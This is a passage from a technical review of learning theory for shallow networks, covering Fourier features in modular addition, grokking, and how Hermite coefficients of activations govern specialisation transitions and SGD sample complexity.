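where the hats denote Fourier coefficients, the amounts of each frequency in the weights. Each term is a product of three amplitudes, while the penalty limits the sum of their squares. Dividing the same weight length equally among F frequencies multiplies the sum by 1/√F, so using two frequencies instead of one costs 29% of the margin. The best unit therefore has one frequency, and its output phase must be φ + ψ. To give all p² pairs the same margin, the network as a whole must use every frequency.

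The theorem applies to z² networks without bias that have at least 4(p − 1) units. It measures weight size by the sum of the cubed norms of the units' weight vectors. This measure suits these networks because their output is cubic in the weights, so splitting a unit into smaller copies with the same total output leaves the sum unchanged. Ordinary weight decay sums the squared norms, which favours fewer, larger units, and the theorem does not cover it. In experiments with the cubic penalty, the trained z² networks approached the predicted margin, and almost every unit had a single frequency.

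The theorem assumes training on all p² pairs, so it does not address generalisation to unseen pairs. It identifies the best weights but does not show that gradient descent finds them.

### How training finds the cosines

Two papers from 2026 analyse the start of training from small weights. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, study a z² network in which both numbers use the same input weights, so that u = v and φ = ψ. While the outputs are small, the network assigns nearly equal probability to all answers, and the units do not affect one another. Within a unit, the frequencies do not interact either. Let P be the amplitude of one frequency in the input weights, Q its amplitude in the output weights, and D the difference between 2φ and the output phase. Then approximately

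dP/dt = 2pPQ cos D, dQ/dt = pP² cos D,

and D moves towards zero.

Once D is zero and P = √2 Q, the second equation becomes dQ/dt = 2pQ², with solution Q = Q₀/(1 − 2pQ₀t). Q grows faster than exponentially and would diverge in finite time if the approximation still held. A small initial lead is therefore decisive, since a frequency that starts 10% lower has grown only tenfold when the leader diverges.

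He et al. prove that, in this early stage, a unit that starts with one frequency keeps it and its phases align. They also prove that, in a unit that starts with many equally strong frequencies, the one with the smallest initial D comes to dominate with high probability. The same acceleration makes the few best-aligned units outgrow the rest and dominate the output, so training with the square activation was often unstable. They suggest normalised gradient steps to reduce the instability, and they used ReLU for their main experiments.

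These proofs start from the Fourier basis. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, derive it from the training data. For each answer c, the table of correct answers is a p × p matrix with a 1 wherever a + b ≡ c (mod p). Reordering its rows turns it into a cyclic shift, and all cyclic shifts share the Fourier vectors as eigenvectors. To leading order, the activation matters only through its second-order Taylor coefficient at zero. The linear term drops out because, for any given a, all answers are equally likely.

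Their analysis also gives weight decay a precise role. With decay rate λ, training follows the same path as without decay, but on a clock that never passes a time proportional to 1/λ. Units whose fastest frequency needs longer than that to take off shrink to zero. Wang and colleagues tested this with GELU networks, replacing 10% of the training labels by random ones:

| Weight decay | Result |
|---|---|
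| 0 | fits all labels, including the random ones; 0% on test pairs |
| 0.0001 | fits all labels and almost all test pairs |
| 0.0005 | solves the task and ignores the random labels |
| 0.001 | does not converge |

With one-hot inputs, all frequencies are equally strong in the data, so the frequency each unit learns is random. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) makes the strengths unequal by encoding the numbers as shifted copies of a pattern made of three waves with strengths 10, 5 and 2.5. A z² network with 18 units then learned the waves one after another, strongest first, with plateaus like those of a network that learns a Gaussian teacher from small initial weights.

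For the delay itself, He and colleagues rely on experiments. They trained ReLU networks on 75% of the pairs for p = 23, with weight decay. The network first memorised its training pairs, using weights with one leading frequency and many smaller ones. Its test accuracy reached about 70%, but only because it treats (a, b) and (b, a) alike and had often seen the mirror of a test pair in training. Weight decay then removed the smaller frequencies, and the test loss fell sharply. In a slow last stage, the weights shrank and the remaining errors disappeared.

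### Grokking as a phase transition

Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel (2023), in *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks*, analyse the same z² network at the end of training, assuming that noisy gradient descent has run until the weights follow a Bayesian posterior distribution. The network is wide, with a scaling that allows feature learning, so each hidden unit has its own independent distribution.

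Let X and Y be the squared amplitudes of one frequency in a unit's weights for a and b. The negative log-probability of these amplitudes is p times

½(X + Y) − u e² XY,

plus a stabilising term for large weights. Here e is the fraction of the target that the network has not yet learned, and u grows as the noise falls. The first part is the cost of large weights and the second is the benefit of fitting the labels. Because the benefit is a product, small amplitudes gain almost nothing, and zero always remains a local minimum. As the noise falls, a second minimum at large amplitudes becomes deeper until it is as good as zero. The weights there are Gromov's cosines.

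For p = 401 and 1,000 units, this happens at a noise variance of about 0.227. The units do not all learn a frequency at once, because each one that does reduces e, which weakens the effect driving the others to learn one. Between 0.227 and about 0.175, some units have learned a frequency and others still fluctuate around zero, as droplets and vapour coexist when water condenses. As the noise variance falls across this range, e falls from 1 to 0.7.

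Rubin and colleagues obtained these numbers by solving the equations of their theory, not by training networks on modular addition. The theory replaces the training set with the full addition table, so it has no gap between training and test error. It explains why the cosine features appear abruptly as the noise level changes, but not why test accuracy lags behind training accuracy.

### ReLU networks

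ReLU networks learn nearly the same features. In ReLU networks that Morwani and colleagues trained with ordinary weight decay for p = 71, the strongest frequency typically accounted for about 90% of the squared amplitude of a unit's input weights, compared with almost 100% in their quadratic networks. Gromov found that the cosine weights also solve the task with ReLU in place of the square, although reaching 100% accuracy then takes more units. With GELU, it takes a very large width.

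He and colleagues trained a ReLU network on modular addition with p = 23, then replaced the activation without retraining. Accuracy stayed at 100% with z², z⁴ or |z|, but fell to 4.1% with z and 3.6% with z³, about the level of guessing. ReLU equals ½z + ½|z|, and the linear term cancels across units with evenly spread phases, leaving ½|z|, which is an even function like the square.

The identity cos A + cos B = 2 cos((A − B)/2) cos((A + B)/2) shows how the two differ. Squaring the factor that contains the sum gives

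cos²((A + B)/2) = ½ + ½cos(A + B),

with nothing left over, whereas the absolute value gives

|cos((A + B)/2)| = 2/π + (4/3π) cos(A + B) − (4/15π) cos(2(A + B)) + …

The square and the absolute value both produce the useful wave cos(A + B), but the absolute value adds an infinite series of waves at multiples of that wave's frequency, the first of which is a fifth as large. These extra waves have leftover phases and cancel only on average, which helps explain why ReLU needs more width. They also affect training, as He and colleagues show that a ReLU unit's gradient contains components at multiples of its main frequency, with strength that falls with the inverse square of the multiple.

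Even for z², much of what the hidden units compute is of no use to the output. *Flat Loss, Evolving Features* (Kumar and Sankaranarayanan, 2026) finds that 2/5 of the hidden activity in the maximum-margin z² network depends only on a + b. In the expansion of (cos A + cos B)², the waves in a + b and a − b have variance ½ each and those in 2a and 2b have ⅛ each, so the a + b wave accounts for ½ out of a total variance of 5/4.

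Their main results are theorems about ReLU networks with one hidden layer and no bias. For every prime p of at least 101 and a sufficiently wide network, they construct starting weights from which test accuracy rises from 0% to 100% while every training pair stays correctly classified and the training loss stays within 0.0201 of log p, the loss from uniform guessing. The theorems use gradient steps of fixed length, so the weights keep moving even where the loss is nearly flat. The theorems do not show that training from random weights reaches such a starting point. In experiments from random weights with p = 31 and 512 units, all 20 runs went from zero to over 90% test accuracy while the training loss varied by less than 8%.

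A ReLU unit can also fail to learn a frequency. *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (Memana, 2026) studies a network with one ReLU unit and finds starting weights, which occur with positive probability under random initialisation, from which the unit becomes inactive for every input. Its weights then contain all frequencies equally. In another case the unit stays active but memorises a single pair. Both cases need an activation that is exactly zero on half the line, unlike the square. The construction starts with a unit that is active on only one of the p² pairs, which is very unlikely for large p, so the result rules out a universal theorem but is weak evidence about how wide networks behave.

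### Transformers

In 2023, Nanda, Chan and colleagues reverse-engineered small transformers trained on modular addition and found the same waves. The transformers represent a and b as points on a circle, combine them into a rotation by a + b, and score each answer c by cos(ω(a + b − c)). Their frequencies and scores match those of the quadratic network. The networks differ in how they multiply the two waves, which a z² unit does through the cross term of a single square.

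Zhong et al. showed in the same year that transformers can also solve the task in more than one way, through two mechanisms they called the Clock and the Pizza. He et al. point out that z² networks with shared input weights have a weakness that Zhong et al. had described. When φ = ψ, the phases also cancel in the terms with 2a − c and 2b − c. The signal of each unit then carries a factor cos²(ω(a − b)/2), which is nearly zero for some pairs. Summed over all frequencies, the output has false peaks at c = 2a and c = 2b, half as high as the correct one when a and b differ. The network still answers correctly, and using separate input weights for a and b removes the false peaks.

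The maximum-margin solution uses every frequency, but one is enough for a correct answer because a single cosine peaks at c = a + b. For p = 97, however, its value at the neighbouring answers is only 0.2% lower. He and colleagues measured the cross-entropy loss of constructed networks with 128 units and p = 23, and found 1.64 with one frequency, 0.029 with four and about 10⁻¹⁴ with all eleven. Yarotsky and colleagues cite a claim by McCracken and colleagues that multilayer perceptrons and transformers both solve the task with the same abstract algorithm, an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem.

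## Which results hold for ReLU, tanh and other activations

A network needs only the even part of its activation for modular addition, so ReLU can replace the square there. For Gaussian inputs, expanding an activation in Hermite polynomials shows how much of it is quadratic. The size of this quadratic part largely determines which results on quadratic networks carry over.

### Splitting an activation by degree

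There is one Hermite polynomial for each degree, starting with He₀ = 1, He₁ = z, He₂ = z² − 1 and He₃ = z³ − 3z. If z is a standard Gaussian, the product of two different ones averages to zero, and the square of He_ℓ averages to ℓ!. An activation therefore splits into independent pieces:

σ(z) = Σ_ℓ (μ_ℓ/ℓ!) He_ℓ(z), with μ_ℓ = E[σ(z) He_ℓ(z)].

Here μ_ℓ is an activation's Hermite coefficient of degree ℓ. The square activation equals He₂ + 1, so only μ₀ and μ₂ are nonzero. ReLU has μ₁ = ½, μ₀ = μ₂ = 1/√(2π) ≈ 0.40, and nonzero coefficients at all higher even degrees. Tanh is odd, so its even-degree coefficients, including μ₂, are zero.

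Degree ℓ contributes μ_ℓ²/ℓ! to the variance of the unit's output. The table gives the shares.

| Activation | Degree 1 | Degree 2 | Degree 3 and above |
|---|---|---|---|
| square | 0 | 100% | 0 |
| absolute value | 0 | 87.6% | 12.4% |
| ReLU | 73.3% | 23.3% | 3.3% |
| tanh(z) | 93.0% | 0 | 7.0% |
| tanh(2z) | 83.8% | 0 | 16.2% |
| z³ | 60% | 0 | 40% |
| z³ − 3z | 0 | 0 | 100% |

The same split applies to a whole network f(x) = Σ_j a_j σ(w_j·x) with weight vectors of length 1. Its degree-1 part is μ₁ (Σ_j a_j w_j)·x, and its degree-2 part is

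(μ₂/2)(xᵀSx − tr S), with S = Σ_j a_j w_j w_jᵀ.

Every ReLU network thus contains a centred quadratic network with the same weights, multiplied by 0.20. A tanh network contains none.

To test whether a result carries over, one can ask which coefficients it uses. The kernel formula needs only a Gaussian average, so it has a version for every activation. For two preactivations of variance 1 and correlation c,

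E[σ(z)σ(z′)] = Σ_ℓ (μ_ℓ²/ℓ!) c^ℓ,

which for the square gives the familiar 1 + 2c². Results about learning S apply to the degree-2 part of any activation with μ₂ ≠ 0, as long as the other degrees do no more than add noise. Results that treat S as a complete description of the network fail for other activations, which is why ReLU networks have spurious minima that wide quadratic networks lack.

The test fixes the variance of the preactivations, so it cannot show whether a critical initialisation exists. It is also limited for tangent-kernel corrections, because their powers of m depend on repeated derivatives of the activation, and these derivatives differ between ReLU and smooth functions.

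### How much data each degree needs

A teacher's linear part has d coefficients, so about d examples are enough to learn it, while its quadratic part has about d²/2. When the number of examples n is of order d, the quadratic and higher parts act as label noise, and the best a student can do is linear regression. If the teacher's output weights average zero, the linear, quadratic and higher parts account for the same shares of variance in its output as in the activation. Learning the linear part then leaves an error of 27% of the variance for ReLU and 16% for tanh(2z). When n is of order d², the student can also learn the quadratic part, which can reduce the error to 3.3% for ReLU. The error for tanh(2z) stays at 16% because tanh has no quadratic part.

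The cubic part is a tensor with about d³/6 entries, and a method that learns each entry separately needs about that many examples. But the teacher has only md weights, so when m is proportional to d, it could in principle be determined from on the order of d² examples. To benefit from this smaller number, a student has to match the teacher's individual units.

The reason is a count of overlaps. Take a teacher with weight vectors w_i, a student with weight vectors w′_j, and output weights ±1/√m in both. The covariance between their degree-ℓ parts is proportional to

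(1/m) Σ_ij ± (w_i·w′_j)^ℓ.

Two unrelated unit vectors in d dimensions have an inner product of about 1/√d. The sum has m² terms, so for ℓ = 2 it can reach (1/m) · m² · (1/d) = m/d, which does not vanish as d grows. A student can therefore match the teacher's quadratic part even when each of its units is almost perpendicular to every teacher unit. For ℓ = 3 the sum is at most m/d^(3/2), which goes to zero, so the cubic and higher parts can agree only if individual student and teacher units have overlaps of order 1.

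### The specialisation transition

Barbier, Camilli and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal generalisation and learning transition in extensive-width shallow neural networks near interpolation*, built a theory of the Bayes-optimal student on this observation. It covers any activation with a Hermite expansion, with m = κd and n = αd². A second paper, *Statistical mechanics of extensive-width Bayesian neural networks near interpolation* (Barbier, Camilli and colleagues, 2025), combines the formulas into one and allows output weights of different sizes. For output weights ±1/√m, the error is

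ε = (μ₂²/2)(1 − R) + Σ_(ℓ≥3) (μ_ℓ²/ℓ!)(1 − q^ℓ).

Here R measures the overlap between the student's S and the teacher's S, and q is the average overlap between a student unit and the corresponding teacher unit. The linear part does not appear because the student learns it perfectly.

The equations have one solution with q = 0, which Barbier and colleagues call universal because it depends only on the mean and variance of the teacher's weights, not on the rest of their distribution. In this solution, learning S is the matrix problem that Maillard and colleagues solved for the quadratic activation, except that the variance of the activation's higher-degree terms is added to the label noise. For label noise of variance 0.1, the total is 0.111 for ReLU and 0.203 for tanh(2z). With a small modification, the GAMP-RIE algorithm also works for general activations, and its error follows the universal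 solution.

In the other solution, q is positive, meaning that student units have aligned with single teacher units. Barbier and colleagues call this specialisation. To determine which solution describes the optimal student, they compare the average log-probability that each assigns to the labels. Above a critical value of α, it is the specialised solution. For ReLU with Gaussian weights, κ = 0.5, equal output weights and noise variance 0.1, the first paper puts the transition at α ≈ 5.54, or about 11 examples per weight. Simulations deviated slightly from the theory near α = 4, so the exact figure is uncertain.

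If the output weights differ, they act as signal strengths. Units with the largest weights specialise first, and the others follow as the amount of data increases.

### Why the square does not specialise

For Gaussian weights, the theory predicts specialisation only if the activation has a component of degree above two. It predicts none for the square because of the rotation symmetry noted earlier. If all output weights are equal, replacing W by UW for any rotation U of the hidden units does not change WᵀW, so the output stays the same.

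A Gaussian distribution is also unchanged by rotations, so all the rotated versions are equally probable given the data. The optimal student averages over them, so its overlap with any particular teacher unit is zero. With output weights of both signs, the same holds for rotations among units whose output weights share a sign.

A small hint about the teacher cannot remove the rotation symmetry, because the symmetry's dimension, m(m − 1)/2, grows like d², as does the number of examples. If the weights can only be +1 or −1, most rotations produce other values, leaving only permutations and sign changes of the units. These are too few to matter, and a quadratic network with binary weights does specialise.

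Higher-degree terms break the rotational symmetry even for Gaussian weights. Rotating two units by 45 degrees leaves x₁² + x₂² unchanged but turns x₁⁴ + x₂⁴ into ½(x₁⁴ + 6x₁²x₂² + x₂⁴). The teacher's units can therefore be distinguished from rotated versions using the fourth-degree part of ReLU, although this part accounts for only about 2% of the variance.

This is consistent with the results on teachers with power-law output weights, where a quadratic student found the directions one by one. Those teachers have orthogonal weight vectors and clearly different output weights, so the vectors are eigenvectors of S that S determines up to sign. The symmetry argument applies when many units have nearly the same output weight.

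The general theory is also least secure for the square activation. For κ below about 1 and Gaussian weights, its equations seem to favour a positive q, which contradicts the theorem of Xu and colleagues. Setting q = 0 by hand recovers the correct formula. The log-probabilities of the two solutions differ by at most about 1%, so Barbier and colleagues cannot rule out a numerical error. They conjecture that the theory is exact when μ₂ = 0, as for tanh, but not when the activation has a quadratic part, as ReLU does.

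### Simulations with ReLU and tanh

Barbier and colleagues tested the predictions with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a method that draws networks from the posterior distribution. They used 150 inputs, 75 hidden units and noise variance 0.1. For both ReLU and tanh(2z), samplers that started at the teacher's weights followed the specialised solution closely. These runs show that the specialised solution exists and has the predicted error, but not that training can find it.

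When all output weights were equal and sampling started from random weights, the ReLU sampler stayed at the universal solution, while the tanh sampler reached the specialised one. Larger simulations in *Statistical physics of deep learning* suggest that the tanh result depends on the modest size of the earlier simulations. In the larger ones, the error for both activations fell quickly to the universal value and stayed there for a time that grew exponentially with d. With Gaussian output weights, the experiments did not settle whether training gets stuck.

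The error curves have the shapes that the Hermite coefficients imply. For tanh(2z), the optimal error is flat until the transition and then drops suddenly, because there is no quadratic part to learn before it. ReLU has a quadratic part, so its error declines gradually before the transition. When the output weights could take four values, ±1/√5 and ±3/√5 (before division by √m), the units with weights of larger magnitude specialised first. For tanh(2z), the other units specialised near α = 5, which reduced the error only slightly.

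Adam, a standard variant of gradient descent, also stalled. The ReLU students it trained stopped at twice the universal error, the same factor that Maillard and colleagues found for gradient descent on quadratic networks. A student with 500 units, five times as many as the teacher, reached 6/5 of the universal error, which is what averaging five independent samples would give. The extra width therefore had the effect of averaging but did not produce specialisation. The tanh students stalled close to the universal error. Without specialisation, a tanh network is effectively a linear model fitting a noisy linear target, and ordinary optimisers already perform well on that problem.

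For correlated inputs, tanh is easier to analyse than the square. The theory extends to Gaussian inputs with any covariance matrix if μ₂ = 0, as for tanh. It also predicted the error on MNIST images, reduced to 12 × 12 pixels and labelled by a random tanh teacher, except at small sample sizes. If μ₂ ≠ 0, as for the square, correlated inputs break the rotational symmetry that the matrix formulas rely on, and the problem is open.

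### The information exponent

The theory of the optimal student does not describe how gradient descent finds a direction. Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath (2020), in *Online stochastic gradient descent on non-convex losses from high-dimensional inference*, answered this for one unit. The teacher computes σ(w*·x), and the student σ(w·x), with both weight vectors of length 1. Each SGD step uses a new example with standard Gaussian inputs. If q = w·w* is the overlap, the expected loss is, up to a constant factor,

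Σ_ℓ (μ_ℓ²/ℓ!)(1 − q^ℓ),

plus the label noise. A random start has an overlap of about 1/√d, so the lowest nonzero degree above 0 dominates at first. Its degree k is the information exponent. ReLU, tanh and the sigmoid have k = 1, the square and the absolute value have k = 2, and z³ − 3z has k = 3. The function z³ has k = 1, so subtracting 3z changes the problem completely.

Let the step size be η/d. Near the start, each step increases the overlap by about (η/d)q^(k−1), up to a constant.

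- For k = 1 the increase is constant, and a number of steps slightly above order d is enough.
- For k = 2 the overlap grows exponentially from 1/√d, which takes about d log d steps.
- For k ≥ 3 the growth is slower at the start, and the overlap needs T ≈ d^(k/2)/η steps to become large.

Noise from individual examples also limits η. Over T steps it shifts the overlap by about η√T/d, which must stay below the initial 1/√d, so η can be at most about √(d/T). Setting η to this limit in the estimate for k ≥ 3 gives T ≈ d^(k−1). The proved thresholds have this form up to logarithmic factors, which the table omits along with all constants.

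| Lowest degree k | Example | Examples needed | For d = 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ReLU | d | 3,000 |
| 2 | square | d log d | 24,000 |
| 3 | z³ − 3z | d² | 9 million |
| 4 | He₄ | d³ | 27 billion |

For k of 2 or more, SGD uses almost all the data to escape the region around its random start. After that, about d more examples are enough for any activation. In experiments with d = 3,000, SGD with z³ − 3z used most of 90 million examples to reach a sizeable overlap. When it started from an overlap of 0.5, it converged quickly with 1.5 million examples, as it did with the square.

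The exponent also applies when student and teacher have different activations. The loss then contains the products of their coefficients at each degree. A square student and a tanh teacher have no degree in common, so the expected loss is the same for every w, and SGD moves at random and learns nothing. A square student and a ReLU teacher share degree 2, so the student finds the teacher's direction up to sign, but it needs about d log d examples because it cannot use the teacher's linear part.

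In a network with many units, a linear part helps much less, because it depends only on the combination Σ_j a_j w_j, not on the separate vectors. Once a wide ReLU student has learned the linear and quadratic parts, the next part has degree 4, and one-pass SGD on a single unit would need about d³ examples to learn it. Adam had only about d² examples in the experiments above. It reused them many times, so the bound does not strictly apply, but the comparison makes the long plateaus less surprising.

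### Thresholds for individual units

The degree that controls the speed of SGD also controls what an optimal method can learn. *Sharp feature-learning transitions and Bayes-optimal neural scaling laws in extensive-width networks* treats wide teachers with μ₂ = 0. Each teacher unit j has its own signal-to-noise ratio,

snr_j = (n/d) a_j²/(s² + ε),

where s² is the variance of the label noise and ε the student's current error. The other units enter only through ε, so each unit becomes a separate problem. Its overlap q is the value between 0 and 1 that maximises

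snr_j · g(q) + q + ln(1 − q), with g(q) = Σ_ℓ (μ_ℓ²/ℓ!) q^ℓ.

For small q, the last two terms are about −q²/2. With a single unit, a linear term in g always outweighs this, so some learning occurs at any signal strength. A quadratic term outweighs it only when snr_j exceeds 1/μ₂², and for the absolute value the overlap then grows continuously from zero. If the lowest-order term in g is q³, zero always remains a local maximum, and the overlap has to jump to another maximum away from zero. For z³ − 3z, scaled to variance 1, q jumps from 0 to about 0.65 at snr_j ≈ 1.46.

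In a wide teacher with output weights of different sizes, the units pass the threshold one at a time, and the error falls in small steps. If the output weights decay like j^(−γ) with γ > 1/2, the number of learnable units grows with n/d at the same rate as the number of directions that stand out from the noise in a quadratic network.

The simulations that support these equations started with the units predicted to be learnable already equal to the teacher's, so they confirm the predicted overlaps and errors but do not test how many units are learnable. Adam, starting from random weights, followed the predicted scaling for a tanh(2z) teacher with 100 units, but roughly the weakest 5% of the units stayed unlearned even with plenty of data. Fast algorithms may be unable to find these units even though the data determine them, or the failure may come from the training settings.

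### Two or more hidden layers

With two hidden layers, a student can learn a product of weight matrices without learning the factors, much as it can learn S without learning W. *Statistical physics of deep learning* shows this for activations with μ₂ = 0. For tanh(2z) with Gaussian output weights, the first hidden layer specialises before the second. This order is possible because the linear part of the outer tanh connects the first layer to the output through weights that the student can treat as known. If all output weights are equal, the student learns the product of the two matrices and the second layer together, in one sharp transition.

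With three or more hidden layers, the theory also removes the linear part of the activation, and all layers then specialise at the same time. Deeper teachers are harder to learn. With all widths equal to d, a two-hidden-layer tanh network had a larger optimal error than a one-hidden-layer network at the same number of examples per weight.

The 2026 analysis extends the unit-by-unit description to two hidden layers of widths m₁ and m₂, both proportional to d. The optimal student learns nothing until n is of order m₁d. It then learns the first layer and the strongest second-layer units in a single jump, and after that its error falls like m₁d/n for every choice of output weights. Simulations agreed with these predictions, which, like the other formulas for specialisation, come from methods of statistical physics and have not been fully proved.
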